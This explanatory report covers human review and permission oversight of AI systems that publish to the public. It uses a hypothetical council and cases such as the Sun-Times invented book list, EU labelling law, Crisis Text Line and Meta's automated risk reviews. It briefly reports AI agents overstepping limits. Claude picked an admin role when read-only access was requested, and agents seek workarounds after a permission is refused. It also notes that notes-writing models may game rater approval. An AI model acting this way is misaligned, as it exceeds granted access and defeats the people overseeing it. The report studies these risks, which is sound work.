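Eastmere's neighbourhood summary isn't needed within the hour. Someone reviewing a publication like this has time to open the documents behind it, look up a name or ring a council officer, whereas a chatbot company's reviewer has to judge a worrying message from the chat alone. The extra time helps only if the publication's reviewer knows which questions to settle before signing.

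Each claim needs a source that exists and supports it. The reviewer also has to check whether the text names anyone or lets readers work out who someone is. For example, a summary might say that a court will hear an eviction case on Tuesday against a family with newborn twins on Ferry Lane. Even though the summary doesn't name the family, neighbours could identify them. The reviewer should therefore consider what readers who already know something about a person, such as neighbours, employers or a former partner, could work out. Figures drawn from protected records can also reveal who someone is and need a separate check.

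A true statement can still be unfit for its audience. For example, a page saying that an insurer pays for a treatment may be accurate for some members and mislead the rest. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used AI to look for problems on German health insurers' public pages, including promises of benefits that leave out the conditions. Someone must also be responsible for the text, have the power to change or withdraw it, and be reachable by anyone it harms.

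### Why one final read misses so much

Separate checks work better than the single read-through just before publication that many organisations use, because each reviewer works from different evidence. A person reading a finished page is good at spotting clumsy or unsuitable wording but poor at spotting an invented source, which reads like a real one.

| Check | What the reviewer has open | Error that a final read tends to miss |
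|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each cited book, record or web page | The source does not exist |
| Claims | The source passage beside the sentence | The source exists but says something else |
| People | The text, and whatever locals or a search engine can add | Readers can identify someone the text does not name |
| Final text | The page exactly as readers will see it | None, if the earlier checks were sound |

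Adding a different kind of check before publication usually helps more than adding another final reader. Suppose, for illustration, that one final reader catches 90% of bad wording but only 10% of invented sources. A second, equally good reader would raise those figures to at most 99% and 19%, and probably less, since a title that looks plausible to one reader will look plausible to the other. Someone who looks up every source might catch nearly all the invented ones.

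Software can do part of the source check. In Möller's audit, a program searched each web page for the passage the AI attributed to it and failed to find it in 4,631 of 35,998 cases (13%). Faulty copies of the pages may explain some of these failures, but a person should check each one before anyone relies on the quotation. A match shows only that the page contains the passage. Möller also warns of "double blindness", where a page and the AI checking it rely on the same outdated law. To catch that kind of error, the reviewer needs the current official text.

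More checks take more time, and they can lead each reviewer to assume another has done the work. Every check therefore needs its own named person, who records what they opened. A notice of new library hours doesn't need four reviewers, but a text about evictions might.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited invented novels to well-known authors, including *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* to Andy Weir, and gave each a plausible plot. The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the supplement.

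At least three parties could have caught the error. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who compiled the list, told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the results, but had not this time. He took all the blame.

King Features, the Hearst-owned syndicate that sold the supplement to newspapers, said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. It ended its relationship with him. Such a ban depends on writers disclosing that they used AI. Looking up the titles would have exposed the error even without that disclosure.

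The newspaper did not check either. It said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. Victor Lim, marketing director at its parent company, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that the paper did not usually review such sections because they came from another newspaper publisher. He said the paper had wrongly assumed that the publisher had an editorial process. Melissa Bell, the parent company's chief executive, later apologised to readers. She accepted that AI had played a part, but wrote that people's choices at every step had let the list into print.

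Bell's account is persuasive. Each organisation relied on the one before it to check the text, so a text that seemed to have passed through several organisations had received no effective review. An editor who only read the page might well have missed the error, because the authors were real and the prose was ordinary. Fifteen searches in a library catalogue would have caught it in under half an hour.

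The paper removed the supplement from its digital edition and promised not to charge subscribers for it. It also said it would hold licensed material to its own editorial standards and tell readers where that material came from. These changes are sensible, but a rule requiring editors to review licensed pages will help only if someone also checks the facts.

### Approving one exact version

Even a thorough review protects readers only if the published text is the one the reviewer approved. Suppose Eastmere's reviewer removes "Ferry Lane" from the eviction item and signs off the summary at 4 pm. At 5 pm the system shortens its original draft for the council's phone app, and the street name reappears. Residents then read text that nobody approved, although the record shows an approval.

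Software testing raises the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each test verdict to one version of the code, so a corrected version needs a new verdict. It also distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the work, from a gate, which controls whether the next step can happen.

A council can use a hash to check that a web page hasn't changed since a reviewer approved it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one comma changes. When the reviewer signs off, the software stores the hash of everything she saw. Just before publication, it calculates the hash again and puts the page back on hold if the two differ.

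The stored version has to include everything readers will see, such as the headline, photographs, captions and any social media post announcing the page. Each translation and shortened version needs its own approval. If part of a page updates itself, such as a table of river levels, the reviewer can approve only the surrounding text and the rule that selects the figures.

If any edit cancels the approval, even fixing a misplaced comma requires a new one. A reviewer who has to approve a text five times may stop reading it. Showing her only the changes since her last approval would help, with a button to open the full text. A correction to a harmful page should have a faster route, because the error would stay online during a full review.

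### When European law requires a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI produced or altered it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only extension was for machine-readable marks, which makers of older AI systems had until 2 December to add. A text that AI wrote before August still needs a label if an organisation publishes it later.

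The rule covers a lot of ordinary public information. In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) gives the examples of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's AI-written storm warning on social media. The rule doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, because that summary isn't published. If Eastmere were in the EU, its neighbourhood summary would very probably need a label, and so would its flood alerts, unless an exception applied.

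The main exception applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on its substance, and uses that power. A spell-check, a review by a second AI system, a written policy that nobody applies or an editor's cursory approval does not count.

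Whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for the publication, and their identity and contact details must be easy to find. Some organisations may have to change their websites. In May 2026, before the rule applied, Möller's audit of 84 German insurers' sites found that only 11 had a clear public statement of who was responsible for the content, and another 43 had a partial one. An AI did the first round of coding, so the counts are approximate.

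Under the guidelines, the exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after a person has signed off the text. Eastmere's shortened app version would therefore need a new review or a label, even though the council had properly reviewed the longer version.

Public safety warnings qualify for the exception if an official approves them before they go out and the responsible agency takes responsibility for them. Eastmere's duty officer, who checks the gauge and the camera before sending the flood message, would meet that test, but an officer who checked only the spelling would not. If nobody responded and the timeout rule released the message, it would not have had human review and would probably need a label. The council should therefore build the label into the automatic version of its template now, because staff are unlikely to think of it at 2 am. Police warnings can be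 exempt even without review, but only where a law authorises that use of AI to deal with crime.

Publishers who break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Organisations can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. About 190 had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Its rules on review changed during drafting. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected that the first draft's procedures and documentation would be hard to apply and raised problems for press freedom. The final code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories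 must name the responsible person and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but need not document the review of each text.

That compromise suits a newspaper, which may have sources to protect, but it is a poor model for a council. If a resident complains that a summary exposed her eviction, a general description of the council's procedures won't show whether anyone read that summary. Eastmere should record each sign-off, although the code doesn't require it.

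Article 50(4) does not require review, since a publisher can put out unchecked text as long as it carries a label. Readers then know how the text was made, but its errors remain. The rule gives publishers who want to avoid the label a reason to review their texts, but also a reason to claim a review that never happened. Readers of an unlabelled page cannot tell whether the review took place.

### New York's bill on AI in news

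New York's legislature considered a direct duty to review AI-created news before publication and then dropped it. Assemblywoman Nily Rozic introduced the FAIR News Act in August 2025. When she and Senator Patricia Fahy announced an amended version in February 2026, they said that an employee with editorial control would have to do this review, according to the New York State Senate. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows in its list of contents that earlier versions had sections on overseeing AI systems and protecting workers, while the final one has only transparency requirements and enforcement.

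The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul must sign or veto the bill by 31 December 2026, and that it would take effect 60 days after she signed it.

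A New York bill would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, lists penalties of $1,000 for a first offence, $5,000 for later ones, and possibly a court order against further publication. The only exemption covers content eligible for copyright registration, which depends on how much a human author contributed. An AI-written article that an editor had fact-checked line by line could therefore still need a label in New York, although it would not need one in the EU. Readers would learn more about who wrote an article than under the EU rule, but newsrooms would have less reason to check AI-written articles because checking would not exempt them from the label.

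Supporters want enforceable rules because newsrooms can change their own guidelines at any time. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the law would hold newsrooms to the standards they already claim to follow. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, worries that nobody knows what counts as "substantially", so editors acting in good faith could break the law. Gabe Rottman, of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, objects to the state dictating what a news organisation says about its own work, and to courts being able to stop publication.

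Rottman's objection is the more serious, because better drafting could clarify "substantially" but would still leave the state involved in the newsroom. Hochul has sent mixed signals. She signed a law on labelling AI-generated performers in advertisements, but in November she vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate output. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she thought it too broad and open to challenge on free-speech grounds. Advertising has weaker constitutional protection than news, so the veto may be the better guide.

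### Findings about named insurers

Review matters most when the text accuses someone. Möller's audit covered 56,198 pages on 84 websites and sub-sites of Germany's statutory health insurers. Simple rules and a cheap AI model sorted the pages, and a more thorough AI review examined those that seemed most likely to have problems. This produced 35,998 records of passages that might need attention, and 21,452 of them went into a queue for case-by-case review.

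Möller published the totals and patterns but no accusations against named insurers. Under the audit's rules, a public claim about a page or an insurer needs a quotation that someone can find on the page, its context, a check against an official source where one applies, a review of the counterarguments and a documented human decision. The counterargument review is especially useful because it makes the reviewer look for reasons the insurer might be right.

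The audit's own tests support this caution. Möller gave 191 flagged cases to two AI models and could match up their answers for 182. The models agreed on how to handle 75.8% of those 182 cases. With the way the models distributed their labels, they would have agreed on 48.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore

(0.758 − 0.484) ÷ (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.53

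The models achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Even perfect agreement would not show that they were right, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. In another test, a model re-examined 300 pages that the system had given low priority, chosen because they were more likely than most to contain a missed problem, and flagged 100 of them. Neither passing the screening nor being flagged therefore proves whether a page is correct.

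No human experts graded a sample of the findings, so the audit gives no error rate. It measures how much work is waiting for reviewers, and Möller does not present it as more than that. Möller is a consultant who built the system and keeps its code private.

Holding the findings back can also do harm, because patients will go on reading any flagged medical claims that are wrong. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing the queue would take one person about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years. An auditor could avoid both waiting that long and publishing everything by privately sending each insurer its own flagged passages, starting with the medical ones, so that its editors can fix the real errors. A false finding would then take up a few minutes of an editor's time instead of damaging the insurer's reputation. Möller proposes recording whether returned findings lead to a correction, a clarification,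 a rejection or nothing, which would also begin to show how often the AI is right.

### Letting readers decide

X, formerly Twitter, lets users decide which Community Notes to publish. Volunteers write these short notes to add context beneath misleading posts, and X publishes a note only after enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs draft notes, which it labels as AI-written. The programs cannot rate notes, and their drafts must pass the same test as human ones.

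A simple majority would let the larger political side decide everything, so X uses a formula that discounts support from like-minded people. In its published form, the formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates notes, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software estimates from past ratings. i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, and the note appears if i_n reaches about 0.4.

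Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally generous, and the two sides sit at +1 and −1 on the scale. One side rates note A 1 and the other rates it 0. The formula then gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, so the note stays hidden, even if 90% of its raters come from the side that likes it. Both sides rate note B 0.8, so its i_n is 0.6 and it appears. The real calculation adds corrections that pull these values towards zero, but the principle is the same.

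In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue for adding AI writers to the system. They argue that AI can write notes faster and for more posts while people still decide which ones appear. Developers can also train the models on the raters' judgments, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper is an argument and a research plan, so it offers little evidence on how well the arrangement works.

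The paper also acknowledges risks. A model trained to win approval may learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Human volunteers may stop writing notes if machines always write them first. Requiring agreement across political divides protects well against partisan notes, but less well against false claims that both sides find plausible. To catch such claims, raters would need to open the source, as a fact-checker would, and the formula does not measure whether they did.

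AI drafts could also leave raters with more notes than they can handle. Suppose volunteers give 10,000 ratings a day and the formula needs 20 to judge a note, which is enough for 500 notes a day. If AI writers increase the number of drafts from 400 to 2,000 a day and raters spread themselves evenly, each draft gets five ratings and the formula can't judge any of them, including the good notes that people wrote. Volunteers elsewhere already report this kind of strain. At a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025), participants warned that AI content could overwhelm moderators, crowd out human contributions and discourage volunteers.

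X mainly protects raters by requiring AI writers to earn the right to submit notes, then adjusting how many they can submit based on how raters judge their work. This is better than a flat limit because it favours the writers whose drafts waste the least of the raters' time. It does not protect raters when many new AI writers arrive at once, so X also needs a limit on the total number of notes from all AI writers.

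The arrangement also leaves nobody answerable for a particular note. Eastmere's duty officer signs under her own name, but when 40 strangers find a false note helpful, the person it harms has no signatory to call. The raters also cannot vote on whether X should use AI writers, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors have forced a halt to an AI feature they opposed.

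## Review of changes in data permission

Residents may never learn of a change in data permissions, whereas someone harmed by a false Community Note can at least read it and complain. There are five main kinds of permission change.

| Kind of change | Example at Eastmere | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | The firm that sends flood texts receives residents' names as well as the alert | The firm already works for the council |
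| New purpose | Staff use phone numbers collected for flood alerts to chase unpaid tax | No new data moves |
| New data field | The housing file gains a column for health conditions | The same people read the same file |
| Longer retention | The council keeps incident logs for seven years instead of one | Nobody gains access |
| Wider access for an AI agent | The system searches every housing file instead of one folder | It could already read some of them |

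A reviewer who compares each change only with the previous day's permissions will probably approve all five, because each change is small. The harm often comes from a combination of permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may not be in the action itself. Eastmere's system may have good reason to read housing files and good reason to publish the neighbourhood summary, but with both permissions it can reveal an eviction in that summary. If the system already holds ten permissions, an eleventh creates ten new pairs to check, and the request form will probably list none of them.

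Reviewers also get little feedback on their mistakes. People complain about a false flood alert within hours, but a bad permission goes unnoticed until somebody misuses the data, perhaps years after the person who approved it has left.

### Reviewing one request

When the system requests permission to read the register of residents on home oxygen, for example, the reviewer should start by comparing the old and new permissions field by field.

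| | Now | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The care team | The care team and the whole AI system | The care team and the flood-alert function |
| Purpose | Home visits | Home visits and "service improvement" | Home visits and deciding whom to ring first in a flood |
| Fields | The full record | The full record | Address and phone number only |
| Copies | None | Kept without limit | Deleted after each flood |
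| End date | Yearly check | None | 31 March |

The comparison draws attention to the phrase "service improvement", which would cover almost anything. It should also show what a permission allows in practice, because names and descriptions can leave out a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude, the company's AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude selected a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

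Next, the reviewer names the people affected, because a count of "140 records" would not bring to mind a resident hiding from a violent former partner. The people affected include the residents on the register, relatives whose phone numbers it holds, and anyone who, like that resident, could suffer unusual harm.

Someone other than the requester should then sign off. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the documents that an organisation's AI agents may rely on. Its design makes each person a viewer, editor or reviewer and separates their duties, so that the record shows who made each version eligible for AI use. The design governs what agents read, but not what they do. The lead author works for a company, PromptOwl. In a small council, the only person who understands the register may be the one asking to share it. A manager responsible for the residents'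 care is then a better person to sign off than a colleague in the technology team, who would mostly check whether the connection works. As with a web page, the approval should cover one exact version of the permission.

An expiry date limits the damage from approvals that turn out badly. If Eastmere grants two permissions a week and none expires, it will have 104 in force after a year and 520 after five. If each lapses after 13 weeks, about 26 will be in force at any time, which one person could read through in an afternoon. However, staff will have to handle regular renewals and may come to approve them by reflex. Software can help by letting unused permissions lapse.

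Before a change takes effect, the council should tell the people affected, in a sentence or two, who will see what, why, until when and how to object. It can't write to everyone about every change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden, and people who receive a letter a week will stop opening them. Eastmere could send letters about changes in access to health, housing and police records and list all other changes on a public page.

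Before any real data moves, staff should test that withdrawing permission works. They can add an invented resident to the register, let the system read it, revoke the permission and then ask the system whom it would ring first in a flood. If the invented name comes back, a copy of the data has survived. This test works only inside the council's own systems. Once an outside company holds the data, the council can demand deletion but will struggle to confirm it.

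### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, offers free support by text message from trained volunteers. It gave Loris.ai, a for-profit company, access to conversations from which it had removed identifying details. Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later the nonprofit ended it, saying in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had listened to its community's concerns.

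The most detailed account is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), by danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member. According to boyd, the organisation first stored messages because it could not run the service otherwise. It then used them to train counsellors, to decide whom to answer first when counsellors were short, and to support outside research that it had vetted. Finally, the founder proposed Loris, a company that would sell training in handling difficult conversations. The board agreed, and the nonprofit kept a significant share in the company. The agreement with Loris copied the terms that already applied to researchers.

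The Loris agreement differed little from the step before it, since the same scrubbed data went out under similar controls, but it was far from what someone in despair expects when texting a stranger for help. A permission review needs to compare changes with those expectations, and a board that has approved each earlier step is badly placed to do so.

The terms of service allowed all of this, and the organisation sent texters a link to them. But boyd wrote that "a ToS is not consent" and knew that nobody in crisis reads legal language. The board debated the proposal, and boyd pushed back on parts of it before voting in favour, hoping that wider training would reduce the need for a crisis line. Other directors saw a way to reduce financial risk. The people who signed off had thought hard about ethics, but they governed an organisation that stood to gain, and nobody involved in the decision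 had the job of speaking for texters.

The purpose may have shifted as well. The board approved the sharing to help build tools for training people. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in chats. If the permission had covered only the training tools, this second use would have needed the board's approval too.

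The agreement also outlasted its use. The organisation says Loris accessed nothing after early 2020. New leaders froze the agreement that year and promised to reconsider it in 2022, because staff had raised more urgent problems. That was a reasonable order of priorities, but it left the permission in place for about two more years, until a journalist's story forced a decision. An expiry date would have ended the permission without taking any of the board's time.

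Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), defends the organisation in *Response From Crisis Text Line*, writing that the relationship was public, that the organisation never sold personally identifiable information and that it gained no money from the arrangement. The privacy group EPIC had earlier supported Crisis Text Line's work on sharing scrubbed data with academics, but EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of such conversations crosses an ethical line however well they are scrubbed. Better anonymisation cannot answer that objection, because it concerns the purpose. FCC commissioner Brendan Carr (2022) also doubted the anonymisation itself and asked both organisations to stop. With hindsight, boyd would have voted no.

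In 2022 the nonprofit said it had asked Loris to delete the data, but Trujillo's 2025 letter says that return or deletion was "required". Neither account says whether anyone checked that Loris complied, or what happened to AI models that Loris had built from the conversations.

Crisis Text Line has since put a plain summary at the top of its terms, and texters can have their data deleted by texting DELETE. But under its *Privacy Policy*, changes still take effect as soon as the organisation posts them, and continuing to use the service counts as acceptance. People who text again therefore accept any changes made since they last used the service, probably without reading them.

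### Who may consent for a group

Asking each texter for consent would have been better than asking none, but individual consent has limits. Training an image generator on a photograph of one person with dwarfism affects how it depicts everyone with dwarfism, and that person can't consent for the others.

Indigenous peoples have long argued that they should have the right to decide how data about them is used. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to an open-data movement concerned mainly with whether others can find and reuse data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, applies similar ideas to its recordings of the Māori language. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship, the broadcaster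 acts as guardian of the recordings, and their use must benefit Māori.

*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers helped three disability organisations write their own licences. The organisations represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments, and each had assembled 400 photographs showing how its members want AI systems to depict them. The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes, taught a 90-minute class on licensing, and then guided each lead through a worksheet for an hour. The leads chose a standard licence from Creative Commons, a widely used system for sharing creative work, and added their own clauses.

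All three organisations chose a version of the licence that requires users to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms, but they added very different conditions. The Kenyan organisation, which works with many visually impaired children, had seen images of disabled people turned into memes. It allowed AI training but banned modification of the photographs and opposed their circulation on social media. Another organisation accepted most uses but banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and any attempt to re-identify people. The organisation for people with dwarfism barred the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries from any use, including medical research, because its members do not want companies to present them as people who need altering. No general-purpose licence would have contained that clause, which is good evidence for letting groups write their own terms.

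The licences start from a standard text that lets anyone adapt the work and use it commercially, so adding a ban on modification or for-profit use creates a contradiction, and a company could cite whichever terms suit it. The organisations also have little means of enforcing the licences. One lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would comply, and whether the owner or the hosting platform had to watch for breaches, but nobody had a good answer.

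It is also unclear who spoke for the members. One lead worried about leading the community astray, which was reasonable because a choice made in an hour could bind thousands of people. That lead's organisation normally puts high-stakes decisions, such as joining a major outside project, to a vote of its elected board. Licences should go to the same vote. Power inside a group can still shift without one, as when the same organisation's conference committee moved registration data to a separate system that the board could not access. Another organisation asks for consent in large WhatsApp groups, where members seem comfortable replying, though refusing in front of everyone may be harder than agreeing.

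Online communities face this problem when researchers want to study them. For *Beyond the Individual* (2025), Zent, Yong and colleagues ran nine workshops with 64 people from Wikipedia, a history forum on Reddit, a site where patients post health updates, and InTheRooms, which hosts recovery meetings for people with addictions. All four communities relied on a few organisers, whom the study calls guardians, to field researchers' requests and turn away harmful ones. One participant called them "pseudo IRBs", after the boards that review research ethics at American universities.

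Guardians notice things that a university board may miss. All four communities opposed research that deceives members, which ethics boards often accept when the risk to each individual is small. InTheRooms members found a bot in their meetings easier to accept if it logged only certain words or behaviours. Limiting the fields recorded therefore affected consent, as it did with the oxygen register.

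But guardians are mostly volunteers with other duties, and requests soon fill their time. Wikipedia once had a committee to screen research proposals, but it ended because of the volume and variety of requests. Wikipedia still has its written rules and a public page where researchers register projects in advance. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, has a safety board that publishes general guidance and comments on proposed studies. A volunteer community can probably sustain no more than written rules and a small board for the hard cases.

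Zent and colleagues worked with communities that had dealt with researchers before and wanted to collaborate, so the findings lean towards good relationships. The communities with the strongest reasons to refuse are the hardest to include in a study of consent. For example, the study left out the Linux community after a partner advised against approaching it, because the researchers' own university had harmed it in earlier research.

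### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets a class of future actions go ahead without new requests. Eastmere might grant one for reading river gauges, where extra prompts would add little, but the council would no longer review each case. The study of user-written policies cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

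Most of the evidence on how people use such options comes from software developers, because their AI coding agents ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 62% had switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Many of the rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

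The 97% figure does not prove fatigue on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 deserved refusal. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

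The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a developer whose files are at risk. But the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session, so they can't explain the fall on their own. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was justifying an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It has since made that reviewer the default for many customers, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

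Independent work supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under deadline pressure. A long record of approvals is therefore a poor reason to grant standing approval.

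Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Some surely reject a plan because they want something else done rather than because they see a danger, but they must still have read it. Eastmere could use this by asking the system to request everything it needs for the flood season at once, with reasons. Another way to reduce prompts is a sandbox, a closed area in which an agent can act freely. Anthropic says sandboxes cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. They work only if someone has set the boundary correctly, which is itself a permission decision.

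Several practitioners reported that an agent can also do more than anyone asked while staying within its permissions. Agents tend to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. A reviewer who refuses access to the oxygen register should therefore also reject the purpose of the request, because the system may otherwise piece together the same list from ambulance logs.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

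Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new features for privacy and safety risks before launch. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The teams would then confirm that they had met the requirements. People would review a project if it raised new risks or if the team asked, but no longer by default.

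Meta cites volume and consistency as its reasons for using AI in risk reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts often spent hours on standard forms before a review could start. AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact questions. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". According to Sherman, people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles anything the rules flag or don't cover.

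This design is sound for questions with settled answers, such as how soon a product must delete a certain kind of data. Software will apply that rule better than a person doing it from memory for the 400th time. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that moving quickly while keeping quality high requires more AI, though with human checks.

Critics reply that the wrong people now make the judgement. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments became box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* argues that such assessments need several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product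 and whom it will affect. Meta told NPR that it automates only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was considering automating decisions about youth risk, AI safety and violent content.

Krieger's point is the strongest, because the rules can act only on what the questionnaire records. A team that reuses old data for a new purpose may truthfully answer that it is collecting nothing new. Crisis Text Line's directors could have described Loris on such a form as a use of scrubbed data, under existing terms, for training, and it might well have passed. Meta says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assessed. Those audits would help most if the auditors read the product plans instead of the teams' answers, and if Meta published how often the plans and answers differed. Protti's post contains no error rates.

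The plan also depends on having enough experts left for the hard cases. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Protti told staff routine work no longer needed as many people. Users in the European Union may see less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters keeps control of decisions about their data.

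### Checking what leaves instead

Some holders of sensitive data do not hand over copies. In a secure research environment, such as those run by national statistics offices and health services, approved researchers analyse records on the holder's own computers and cannot download them. They can take out a table or chart only after trained staff have checked that it does not identify anyone, a step called output checking.

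The checkers look for small counts first. Many environments block any table cell that describes fewer than about ten people, because a reader might recognise them. The checkers also have to compare each result with earlier ones. Suppose one table shows 41 homes with oxygen machines in the Lower Wharf, and a later one shows 40 in the Lower Wharf excluding Ferry Lane. A checker who sees only the second table would release it because 40 is well above ten, but together the tables reveal that one home on Ferry Lane has an oxygen machine.

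Checks like these commonly take days, which is acceptable for research but too slow during a flood. They are also harder when the result is an AI model rather than a table. A trained model may have memorised some of the records, and nobody can tell by reading the model. Staff can test it with questions, as Eastmere would with its invented resident, but a model that passes may still reveal a real name when asked a different question.

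## Who can pause or limit a system

If an AI model passes every output check and later tells a caller who on Ferry Lane has an oxygen machine, somebody has to stop it. Unlike review, which deals with one output at a time, a pause or constraint affects everything the system does next. Several people and organisations may have the power to order either, and they differ in how quickly they can act and how much they know.

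### One output, one function or the whole system

Suppose Eastmere's neighbourhood summary reveals the eviction on Ferry Lane. Pausing the summary function would stop the harm and leave the flood alerts running. If the reviewer only withdrew that item, next week's summary might repeat the mistake. The council could shut down the whole system, but that would also stop the flood alerts. NIST's *Manage*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates switching off one component from switching off the entire system, and advises organisations to work out what else depends on the part they stop.

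Stopping the whole system is right when nobody can tell which part is at fault, or when every function shares the fault, as with a stolen password. Eastmere can stop a single function only if the builders made the functions separable. If all three functions run under one account, Eastmere can only stop them together.

Pausing an alert partway through can also do harm. If an officer pauses the alert function when the flood message has reached 900 of 1,800 households, half the Lower Wharf won't be warned to go upstairs. Eastmere should decide in advance that an alert already going out will either finish or be replaced by a correction. A pause should also discard every unsent draft, because a system that restarts at noon with a timeout rule of "release" could send warnings it drafted at 2 am. The system's passwords should be suspended too, since software that has stopped publishing may still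 be able to read residents' records.

### Limits short of a pause

A constraint often fixes the fault at a lower cost.

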